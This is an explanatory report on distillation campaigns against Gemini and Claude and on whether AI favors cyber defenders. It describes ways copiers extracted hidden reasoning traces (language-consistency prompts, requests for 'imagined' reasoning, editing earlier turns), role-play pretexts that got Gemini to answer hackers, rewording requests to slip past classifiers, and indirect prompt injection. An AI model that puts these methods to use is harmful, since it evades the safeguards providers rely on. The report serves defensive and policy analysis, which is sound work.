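An API customer usually gets only the text. If the teacher happened to write "blue", the loss for that word is simpler:

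loss = −log S(blue)

This comes to about 1.61 and reaches zero only if the student always writes "blue". Training on this one example therefore makes "gray" less likely, even though the student already chose it too rarely. More examples correct this. If the developer asks a thousand times, about 300 of the answers will be "gray", and the student will learn the right proportion from the full set. An API customer can get much of the same information this way but has to pay for many more answers.

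In both cases, the developer adds up the loss over every token in every answer and adjusts the student to reduce the total. The simpler version is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which is how GTIG describes the typical attempt. Some APIs also report the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. These help a little, but the full comparison requires the probability of every possible token and is easiest when the two models divide text into the same tokens.

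Distillation is a standard technique. AI companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and Google Cloud offers it as a service.

### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

When 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, the remainder is 1. A student model trained on only that question and its answer has a single token to learn from, and might learn only that the answer to such questions is 1. It would then get 7¹⁰² wrong, because the remainder there is 4.

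Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its steps in a reasoning trace. To find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, the trace might include that 7 leaves a remainder of 2, that the powers of 2 leave 2, 4, 3 and 1 in a repeating cycle, and that 100 is a multiple of four. A student model trained on this text practices each step, and the same steps work for 7¹⁰². In longer traces, the teacher model also corrects mistakes and tries other approaches, which final answers don't show.

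In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same Qwen model, which has 32 billion parameters. One copy learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and it solved 47 percent of the questions in AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest. Another learned from text written by R1, a stronger model, including R1's reasoning, and it solved 73 percent. The second method also took far less computing.

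### The campaign of more than 100,000 prompts

Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. GTIG identified more than 100,000 prompts from one campaign that tried to make Gemini print its full reasoning. The prompts told the model that the language of its thinking had to be "strictly consistent with the main language of the user input". Because they covered so many kinds of task, GTIG inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

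Models trained mostly on English tend to slip into English, or mix languages, when they reason. DeepSeek had to add a reward to R1's training to keep its reasoning in one language. A company whose customers speak Korean or Portuguese could avoid this problem by training its model on thousands of examples of Gemini's reasoning in those languages.

By itself, the quoted instruction is weak evidence of copying, since a developer building an app for Korean students might write something similar. The volume and breadth of the questions are stronger evidence. GTIG did not publish the rest of the prompt, so outsiders cannot see how the campaign tried to obtain the hidden text.

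According to GTIG, Google's systems recognized the attack "in real time" and lowered the risk, protecting the internal reasoning traces. NBC News Clone's *Google says attackers used 100,000+ prompts to try to clone AI chatbot*, a rewrite of an NBC News story, says the campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts before Google identified it and adjusted Gemini. Those accounts are hard to reconcile if "real time" means Google stopped the campaign at the start. Google's systems may have flagged suspicious prompts as they arrived and withheld the reasoning, while analysts worked out the size of the campaign later. GTIG does not say how many prompts got through before the defense took effect, or whether any of them produced a full trace.

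A Google spokesperson also declined to tell NBC News anything more about the suspects. In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said that all major US AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of such attacks. The first source in his footnote is a GTIG AI Threat Tracker. However, the February report does not accuse any company of distillation or mention any country in connection with it.

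### What 100,000 answers could teach

If every prompt produced one answer, and a full reasoning trace with its answer averaged 5,000 tokens, the campaign could have collected roughly 500 million tokens. If Google's defense worked every time and the campaign got only summaries and answers of about 800 tokens each, the total would be roughly 80 million. Duplicates and bad answers would reduce either figure.

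Two published training sets give a sense of scale. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues created the model s1 by fine-tuning an existing Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. The traces came from Gemini, when Google's API still showed them in full. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which involved reasoning, to distill R1 into smaller models.

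| Training set | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | About 4.7 million |
| Gemini campaign, summaries only | 100,000 | 80 million (estimate) |
| Gemini campaign, full traces | 100,000 | 500 million (estimate) |
| Distilled versions of R1 | About 800,000 | About 3 billion (estimate, at 5,000 tokens per reasoning example) |

With full traces, the campaign would have had about a hundred times as many examples as s1 and an eighth as many as DeepSeek. At $10 per million output tokens, the standard price of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, 500 million tokens would have cost only $5,000.

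That would be more than enough to teach a capable model to reason at greater length, check its work and do both in the user's language. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the score of s1's base model on AIME 2024 from 8 to 15 out of 30. Muennighoff and colleagues had chosen those examples from a pool of 59,000, and training on the whole pool gave hardly better results.

The answers to 100,000 prompts would not be nearly enough to reproduce Gemini. The Qwen model behind s1 already knew a great deal of mathematics, and the traces mainly taught it to use what it knew. Models gain that knowledge in the first stage of training, from trillions of tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 500 million would be about 0.003 percent of that. Text answers would also teach a student model little about images or video. The campaign also spread its questions widely. With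 ten languages and twenty kinds of task, 100,000 prompts come to only 500 for each combination.

The summaries would be much less useful for training because they leave out most of the reasoning steps. A model trained on them could still learn the style of Gemini's answers and some facts.

A narrow model is easier to copy than a broad one. GTIG's example is a model tuned to analyze financial data, which a competitor might query to build a rival product. Hultquist made the same point to NBC News about a model trained on a firm's private trading methods, and expected attacks on smaller companies' models to become common. If a few thousand answers capture most of such a model's value, its owner has less time to notice the copying than Google had.

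### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On the day GTIG published its report, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models and those of other American laboratories to train the next version of R1, and said DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade OpenAI's defenses.

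Eleven days later, Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's share, over 150,000 exchanges, is the closest in size to the Gemini campaign. Its methods were also similar, with prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, for use in training by trial and error, and write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions.

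Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

By September the numbers were far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February and gives these counts for five of them:

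| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, it would have matched the total for the campaign against Gemini in about 50 minutes.

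According to Anthropic, some of these exchanges began as requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers, which the companies secretly forwarded to Claude. They showed the customers Claude's replies and saved at least some of the exchanges as training material, but part of the traffic only served customers. The practice also exposed private data. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company who thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model sent Claude live passwords from several major Chinese firms.

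The counts are a better measure of the effort put into distillation than of the benefit gained from it. Anthropic says its own research shows that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which fits the results of s1. But none of the companies it accuses has shown outsiders what went into its models. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, treats the size of the benefit as the central question. Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argued in February that Chinese progress built on distillation should not count as evidence that the limits had failed.

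GTIG treats distillation as a risk to AI developers rather than to the average user. Anthropic disagrees, because a distilled model does not acquire the original model's safeguards. A developer can train a model on Claude's useful answers and leave out its refusals. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps with almost every task.

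### How providers protect a model

#### Hiding the reasoning

The first defense is to show a summary instead of the full trace. Users still get the gist, but a copier loses most of the text worth training on. Honest developers also lose the full trace, which can help them find out why a model made a mistake. Researchers could no longer build s1 in the same way from Gemini's normal output.

Summaries of a model's reasoning do not protect it if a prompt can get the model to write that reasoning elsewhere. DeepSeek avoided the hidden trace by asking Claude for an imagined explanation. That explanation may differ from what Claude had actually written while thinking, but a clear step-by-step solution is useful for training either way. Anthropic describes another laboratory that tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the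 laboratory then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

#### Recognizing the pattern

A single prompt from such a campaign may look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a request that Claude act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business might send. Tens of thousands of variations on that request from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. Providers therefore look for large volumes of repetitive requests about a narrow range of skills, and for accounts that share payment methods or send requests at the same time.

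A new account that immediately uses its full allowance is also suspicious, as American security agencies point out in their advice to AI companies. So is a personal subscription with the traffic of a large business. But a legitimate company may do both when testing a new product.

Closing accounts does little by itself to stop the copying. One reseller of access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

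#### Making the answers worse to learn from

GTIG mentions "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance" but does not explain them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Savani, Trockman and colleagues, shows how such a defense can work. It relies on the fact that a model can usually continue a sentence in several acceptable ways:

1. The provider keeps a small model of its own as a stand-in for the unknown student.
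2. For each possible next token, it estimates whether training on that token would make the stand-in better or worse at its tasks.
3. It shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the tokens that would make the stand-in worse.
4. The teacher picks its next token from the altered probabilities.

Suppose the teacher model would write "so" with a probability of 50 percent and "then" with 45 percent. If "then" is the worse example for a student model, the provider might lower "so" to 40 percent and raise "then" to 55. A reader would not notice the change, but it would affect a student trained on millions of such choices. The researchers found that, on mathematical problems, students learned considerably less from altered traces than from ordinary traces by an equally accurate teacher.

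The method requires two extra calculations with the small model for every token. A stronger setting harms student models more but also makes the teacher model less accurate. If a provider used the method for everyone, every customer would get slightly worse answers.

Using it only on suspected copiers avoids that, and the security agencies recommend subtly altering the responses such users receive. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying may never find out that their answers are deliberately worse, whereas a customer who is wrongly blocked sees an error message and can complain. Determined copiers are more likely to notice, since Chinese companies, according to the agencies, already test the quality of the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

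#### What the defenses achieved by October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, gives the most specific results. Early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) expresses the same range as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, one of the new measures stops users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, which had helped them extract the reasoning.

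Defenses against copying can also block ordinary users. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but that Anthropic may charge for a legitimate request even if it blocks the answer. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a business that sends a million requests a month would have 1,000 of them wrongly flagged.

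The reduction is large, but it covers only the extraction that Anthropic can measure, so undetected campaigns do not appear in the figures. A small fraction of the largest campaigns is also still a lot of data: 1 percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, or 15 times the whole Gemini campaign. Since s1 needed only 1,000 good examples, the remaining exchanges may be enough for a copier who wants a particular skill.

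When one model is well protected, copiers can also switch to another. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

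### Whether copying a model is theft

GTIG calls distillation without permission "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft" and says it violates Google's terms of service. The second claim is much easier to defend, because Google's terms for the Gemini API forbid customers from using it to develop competing models.

Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called the word "theft" somewhat loaded, since Google had built its own model from material it took from the internet without permission. It also cited a 2023 report about Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. According to *The Information*, people had accused the Bard team of training on ChatGPT answers that users had posted on a public website called ShareGPT. Jacob Devlin, a senior Google researcher, warned the company's leaders that this would violate OpenAI's terms, then resigned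 and joined OpenAI. Google denied the accusation but reportedly stopped using the data.

The ShareGPT case is nearly the same as what Google now complains of, except that the answers were already public and nobody had to question ChatGPT in bulk. The comparison with books is less close, because an author whose book ended up in Gemini's training data had usually made no agreement with Google, so the argument there is mainly about copyright. Neither comparison gives a competitor the right to break Google's terms, but both make it harder for Google to treat learning from someone else's text as obviously theft.

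In American law, a company in Google's position has several possible claims, and they differ in strength:

- **Breach of contract** is the most straightforward. But Google has to identify the customer, and a judgment is hard to enforce against a company abroad.
- **Copyright** is a poor fit. American courts require a human author, which is a problem for text that Gemini wrote, and Google's terms do not claim ownership of the answers.
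- **Trade secrets** are less certain. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law, says that reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret, but that misrepresentation is. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect insurance quotes in enormous numbers could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A court might see 100,000 prompts in the same way.
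- **Fraud** depends on how the copier got access. False identities and stolen credit cards are illegal whatever the copier does with the answers.

Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune* about Anthropic's accusations, described a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The answer can differ from case to case. Anthropic reports fake accounts and stolen cards, while GTIG writes that copiers can use legitimate API access and does not mention false identities or stolen payment details in the Gemini campaign. On the published facts, that campaign was a breach of contract, but no court has had to decide whether it was also theft.

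### What governments have done

In April 2026, the United States began to treat distillation as a matter of national security. Members of the House introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation campaigns (quoted in Associated Press, 2026). The memo did not name a company (Defense One, 2026).

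In the memo, the government promises to share information with AI companies and "explore" ways to hold the copiers accountable. The bill is more concrete. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, officials would have 180 days to determine who had carried out such attacks and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. They would publish a list of the attackers, and the Commerce Department and other agencies would then vote on whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. The president could also freeze their property in the United States, but would not have to. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the government can offer to hold back if a company stops its attacks.

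Competition law is another obstacle. Providers that each see only part of a campaign could pool what they know, but rivals that exchange information risk an antitrust investigation. Just Security reports that uncertainty about the rules has limited what they share, and calls for government guidance like that issued in 2014, which assured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks.

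In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of distilling U.S. companies' models. It lists Gemini models among those that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled. MiniMax was distilling Gemini in late 2025, the period that GTIG's February report covers. This makes it plausible that some of the companies GTIG had in mind were Chinese, but the agencies' report does not mention the campaign of 100,000 prompts or identify who ran it.

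The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them, and it does not make an AI company one of the state hacking groups that GTIG tracks.

The advisory's published dates for DeepSeek's distillation cannot all be right. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, or combined several campaigns.

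The advisory also calls distillation the core of the companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". A few months earlier, Just Security had written that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The agencies may have secret evidence of this, but in the advisory they infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show that the companies valued the answers, but they don't show how good the companies' models would have been without them.

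China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations on 9 September, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. The description of distillation is correct, but it does not rebut the allegations of fake accounts and stolen cards.

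The accusations did not quickly lead to penalties. In mid-October, Zhou wrote that the United States had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to do so and to pass the April bill. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those responsible. It also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, which sanctions on Chinese laboratories alone would not stop.

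## Google's countermeasures and the claim that AI will favor defenders

Google responded in the same way to most of the hackers in its February report. After GTIG tied an account to a group, Google disabled the accounts and developer projects it had connected with the misuse. Google DeepMind then used what GTIG had learned to update Gemini and its classifiers, the separate models that flag or block harmful requests and answers.

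| Step | What it can stop | How a hacker can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Tying an account to a group | Innocent-looking requests from a dangerous user | Use an account with no visible tie to the group |
| Disabling accounts and projects | Further use of those accounts, and malware that needs a key from one of the projects | Open or steal another account, or switch to another provider |
| Updating the classifiers | Requests and answers that resemble known misuse | Reword the request, split it up or invent a better pretext |
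| Training the model to refuse | Help with a whole type of request, whoever asks | Use a model with weaker rules, or run an open model privately |

### What closing an account achieves

Of these measures, only closing accounts works against questions like the ones UNC2970 asked about salaries, which no classifier could reasonably block. The hackers also lose their saved conversations, and any program they have built around the account's API keys stops working.

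Google cannot take back the answers Gemini gave before it closed an account. Once UNC6418 had the email addresses it wanted, it could send its phishing messages without Gemini. The Record wrote that Google had disabled TEMP.Hex's assets but "admitted" that the group included similar targets in its campaign, which suggests that the campaign went ahead despite the closure. GTIG gives no date for either event, so Google may have closed the accounts only after the campaign began.

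A hacker who loses an account can open another, and the account pools and automated sign-ups that some Chinese groups have tried would make this easier. TEMP.Hex was already using other AI tools alongside Gemini, so it lost only part of the AI help it had.

Closing accounts may achieve little. APT42 kept appearing in GTIG's reports despite whatever action Google took after the earlier ones.

More careful hackers may never appear in Google's records. In The Cipher Brief's *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses*, an opinion piece from late 2025, GTIG predicted that hackers would probably avoid mainstream public models when searching for unknown flaws or automating break-ins, which would leave GTIG unable to observe them. Security expert Bruce Schneier writes in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that monitoring by AI companies will become "increasingly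 irrelevant" as people run powerful models on their own computers.

OECD's *Chinese Hackers Use AI to Automate and Conceal Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes Google's finding that Chinese state-linked hackers were using AI models on compromised networks. Their targets were academic, medical and military organizations in North America. The summary does not make clear whether the models themselves ran on the victims' machines. If they did, Google would have had no account to close.

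### Updating the classifiers and the model

Developers train a classifier on examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests, so prompts from real hackers are valuable training data. But such prompts are rare and often look like other users' prompts.

Suppose people send Gemini a million questions about software flaws, and 100 of them come from state hackers. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the hackers' questions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would stop 90 questions from hackers and about 10,000 from everyone else. A stricter setting would catch a few more hackers but also turn away more administrators trying to secure their own servers.

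Training the model itself may work better against reworded requests, because a capable model can recognize the same purpose in different words. It does not stop a hacker who successfully disguises a malicious purpose as legitimate.

In February, GTIG wrote that these updates enabled Gemini to refuse to assist with "these types of attacks moving forward". Google had used almost the same words about the November findings. Yet in GTIG's May report, UNC2814 was giving Gemini the role of a security expert, much as APT31 had done in late 2025, and GTIG noted that it had described the tactic before. It also said that the invented scenarios supported UNC2814's research, which implies that Gemini answered at least some of the questions.

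Gemini seems to have been more reliable when the purpose was obvious. Google had earlier reported that hackers failed when they tried to use Gemini to research ways to abuse Gmail, steal data and bypass account verification.

GTIG refers readers to DeepMind's white paper *Advancing Gemini's Security Safeguards* for details of how Gemini is protected. The paper mainly concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that Gemini reads for an innocent user. It also reports that some defenses that worked against a fixed set of attacks did much worse once the attackers adapted, a lesson that applies to misuse as well.

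### The missing figures

GTIG does not say how many accounts Google closed, how long they had been active or how often users got around Gemini's refusals. UNC795 used Gemini several days a week, which suggests it had access for at least a few weeks, but readers can't tell whether Google stopped it after one month or six.

GTIG says that the activities of APT31, UNC795, APT41 and APT42 "triggered Gemini's safety responses", which would be true even if Gemini had refused only one in a thousand of their requests.

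Google has good reason to keep some of this secret, since refusal rates for particular topics would show hackers what to ask. The total number of closed accounts and the typical time before closure seem less useful to them. Google may withhold these figures because it sometimes leaves an account open to learn more about a group, as it might have done with TEMP.Zagros, whose script revealed the address of its server. GTIG does not say whether it does this, but if it does, a long delay before closure would not always be a failure.

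### Who at Google said AI will favor defenders

Google has made versions of the claim that AI will favor defenders since at least 2024. *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) describes AI as the best opportunity to give defenders "a decisive advantage over attackers". Google wanted to reverse what security specialists call the defender's dilemma, in which a defender has to stop every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once. In *A summer of security* (2025), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that AI could "give the advantage back to security defenders".

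Google repeated the claim around the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. *Staying Ahead of the Shadows* (2026), its paper for the conference, says AI "can tilt the strategic advantage to defenders". After the conference, Walker (2026) wrote in *Resilience in the AI era* that "defenders who use AI gain an advantage". His example was LetsData, a Ukrainian start-up that uses AI to look for signs of propaganda campaigns in millions of media and social media posts. Detecting propaganda is a real benefit, but we can infer little from it about whether companies can keep hackers out of their networks.

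Anton Chuvakin, who advises customers in Google Cloud's security office, made the clearest forecast a month later. *Google Cloud's Anton Chuvakin* (Witts, 2026) quotes him as saying of AI that "in the long term, it would favor defenders". Chuvakin credited the idea to Phil Venables, Google Cloud's former security chief, and said he had initially been skeptical. He expected AI to favor defenders because they have more data.

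The Munich paper describes something AI can do, while Chuvakin makes a long-term prediction. Chris Betz, Google Cloud's current security chief, went further in a 2026 issue of *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, writing that AI had already created "a significant advantage for defenders".

Hultquist, whose team tracks the attackers, sounded less confident. In November 2026, The Hill quoted him as saying defenders would have to embrace "agentic defense" instead of relying on manual effort, "or we risk falling behind". In his summary of the February report, he describes Google's defensive tools but does not predict whether attackers or defenders will win.

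Google also sells defensive AI. Betz was writing about Google AI Threat Defense, which combines Gemini and other models with CodeMender, the cloud security company Wiz and Mandiant's experts.

### The argument for defenders

The argument that AI will favor defenders depends on advantages software makers have over attackers. A company that sells a program has its source code, the text its programmers wrote, while an attacker may have only the finished product, which is harder to analyze. The company can also search the code for flaws before release, so some never reach customers.

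In *How AI can boost defenders*, Rosenblatt (2026) reports Schneier's comment on Google Cloud's podcast that once a defender fixes a flaw, it is gone forever. A single repair can protect every customer who installs it and ruin an exploit that took an attacker months to write.

PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, adds that the defender has the easier job. An attacker has to prove that a weakness is exploitable, and often has to combine several weaknesses to get in. A programmer who sees fragile code can rewrite it, and loses only an hour if the code was never exploitable.

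The customers who run the software have a different advantage. Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, told The Edge Singapore that they know where their important systems are and how their employees normally behave, but have been too slow to use this knowledge. An intruder has to learn these things by exploring the network. An AI agent that already has the information could notice this exploration, for example when an accountant's computer starts listing servers.

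The claim that AI will favor defenders is more convincing for a large software company than for its customers. A hospital can monitor its own network, but it usually can't change the code of the programs it buys, so it has to wait for the maker to release an update and then install it. With open-source software, attackers can read the code as easily as its developers can.

### Big Sleep and CodeMender

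Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws. DeepMind developed it with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. According to The Cipher Brief, Big Sleep had found more than 20 flaws by late 2025, and the software's makers could fix them before hackers used them.

In two of those cases, Google combined Big Sleep with intelligence about attackers who were preparing to use a zero-day. Android Central's *Google is doubling down on cybersecurity using AI* says Big Sleep found CVE-2025-6965, a flaw in SQLite, which is a small database program built into many phones, browsers and apps. The article says hackers were already exploiting the flaw, but GTIG, apparently describing the same one, says they were about to use it and Google stopped them first.

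This is good evidence that defenders can find the right flaw in time. But it is a favorable case, because few companies have both an agent like Big Sleep and a team that can see attacks being prepared.

Other organizations' systems have found flaws on a larger scale. In June 2025, an agent from the company XBOW reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws to companies, often for a reward. The agent had submitted more than 1,000 flaws in a few months, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. The essay also says that seven teams' systems found 54 flaws in four hours of computing time in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

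AI can also help recognize malware. In The Cipher Brief, GTIG describes a piece of malware that used AI tools on its victims' machines and that no antivirus program on VirusTotal flagged. VirusTotal's own language model, which explains what a file's code does, classified it as a severe threat. One success does not show how often the model is right, but language models are good at reading unfamiliar code.

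CodeMender repairs the flaws. According to the Munich paper, it writes patches "completely autonomously", but getting a patch into a product takes longer than writing it. When DeepMind introduced CodeMender in October 2025, the tool had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, about three a week, and people had reviewed every fix before submitting it.

Such reviews are hard to keep up. Chuvakin told Witts about an app he had written that was right 85 percent of the time and badly wrong otherwise. He was supposed to check each result, but gave up within about a day. A bad security patch can stop a payroll system or introduce a new flaw, so companies have more reason to check patches than Chuvakin had to check his app. But thousands of patches would quickly exhaust the people reviewing them.

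### Mathematical proofs about software

A mathematical proof offers stronger protection than a search for flaws, because an agent that finds none may have missed one. A proof that a program never reads beyond the end of its memory covers every input within the proof's scope, including those no tester thought of.

Proving software correct has usually taken experts years of work. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. AI could make such proofs practical for ordinary software, since a model can write a proof and a separate program can check it.

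This would favor defenders, because attackers cannot find a flaw that a correct proof has ruled out, even if their models improve.

Proofs have limits, however. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size does not rule out a crash on larger inputs. A proof also covers only the property that someone chose to prove, so a program that handles its memory correctly can still let the wrong person log in.

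### The zero-day exploit that GTIG believes was built with AI

In May 2026, GTIG reported its first case of a zero-day exploit that it believed hackers had developed with AI. The exploit used a login flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems from a web browser. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it to attack many organizations at once.

The tool used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone. Its developers had written an exception that treated users as trusted when the program should have checked them. The hackers had a script that used this exception to skip the second check. They still needed a valid username and password, but criminals can buy those or steal them with other malware.

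A conventional scanner would have found nothing, because the program ran exactly as written. A language model can detect that one part of the code requires a second check and another part lets it be skipped.

GTIG had high confidence that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The script contained long explanatory comments, detailed help menus and a made-up severity score. An unpublished flaw would not normally have an official score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI helped find the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code.

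GTIG alerted the tool's maker and said that finding the exploit early "may have prevented its use". The Next Web reported without that qualification that Google had prevented the attack.

The case weakens the idea that defenders will search their code first. The tool's developers could have given the same code to a similar model before the criminals did, but the flaw was still there. Defenders have to search all their code, and search it again after every change, while an attacker can choose whichever popular project has the fewest people maintaining it.

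### Why faster repairs may not be enough

Finding a flaw before an attacker does is useful only if someone fixes it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, launched in April 2026, used a model withheld from general release to find flaws in important software. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* reports that developers had patched only 75 of the 530 high-severity flaws disclosed to them, or about 14 percent. Some of the flaws may have been reported only recently, so the final share will probably be higher. But the article also describes many worthless AI-written bug reports, which take developers' time away from the real ones.

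After the developers publish an update, customers have to install it. Large organizations test updates first because a faulty one can break the systems they depend on. The time for which they are exposed is roughly:

days exposed = days to install the update − days attackers need to write an exploit

A company that takes 14 days to install an update is exposed for 10 days if attackers need four to exploit the flaw, as they apparently did with PaperCut. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 13. If AI instead helps the company test and install the update in three days, it is safe from attackers who need four. Defenders therefore have more room to improve than attackers, which supports Google's long-term argument. But the company has to change how it works, while attackers only need a better model. This calculation also only applies when an update exists before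 the attack, which is not the case with a zero-day.

Automatic repair can make things worse for customers who are slow to install updates, because each update gives a system like exploit_agent another clue to a flaw. If CodeMender and similar tools triple the number of security updates, a company that still tests each one for two weeks before installing it will be exposed to three times as many published weaknesses.

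Google accepts much of this in its papers. It has written that companies cannot rely on "human-speed patching protocols", and its *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026), published in July, calls manual patching unsustainable. Hultquist described the same delay in November when he said attackers were using "unfixed issues" more quickly and widely.

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Mandiant's annual M-Trends report, reported that attackers had cut defenders' response time from hours to as little as 22 seconds. However, in a comparison of attackers and defenders, Google gives 22 seconds as the time for a handoff between the attackers' agents. On that reading, the figure measures how fast an attack can move once it is under way, not how soon hackers exploit a new flaw. The same comparison credits Morgan Stanley with a 90-second "resolution". Stopping an attack that quickly would be impressive, but it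 is not the same as repairing the software.

Some software will never get an update. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said in a 2025 conversation with Hultquist that unsupported and poorly maintained programs would increasingly be the biggest source of risk. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he compared what might follow to a West Coast firestorm that destroys things before people build something stronger.

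### Schneier's forecast

Schneier agrees with Chuvakin about the long term but expects several difficult years first. In the interview Rosenblatt published a day before GTIG's February report, Schneier said attackers benefit more in the short term because they have a great deal of old, vulnerable code to attack and don't have to get new tools through a purchasing department. He also said he had not yet seen good defensive AI tools, although his interviewer had just mentioned Big Sleep.

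He had been more pessimistic four months earlier, when he warned in the essay about autonomous hacking that AI threatened to tip the balance completely towards attackers. One of his two co-authors was Heather Adkins, a senior security executive at Google, so the company's experts had not all been as optimistic. The essay also described a possible future in which networks find and repair their own flaws.

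By April 2026, Schneier thought AI would favor defenders in new software, because developers can search for flaws and fix them as they write it. He was less sure about old software. Many internet-connected devices, such as cameras and industrial equipment, have no security team, and some cannot receive updates. He also doubted that AI would become as good at repairing flaws as at finding them, since a repair requires a wider understanding of the system and more testing.

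An attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used program can exploit it against thousands of organizations. Defenders can match this only if they share what they find, because otherwise each has to repeat the same search at its own expense. Even then, attackers can use stolen passwords and deception, which do not depend on a flaw in the software.

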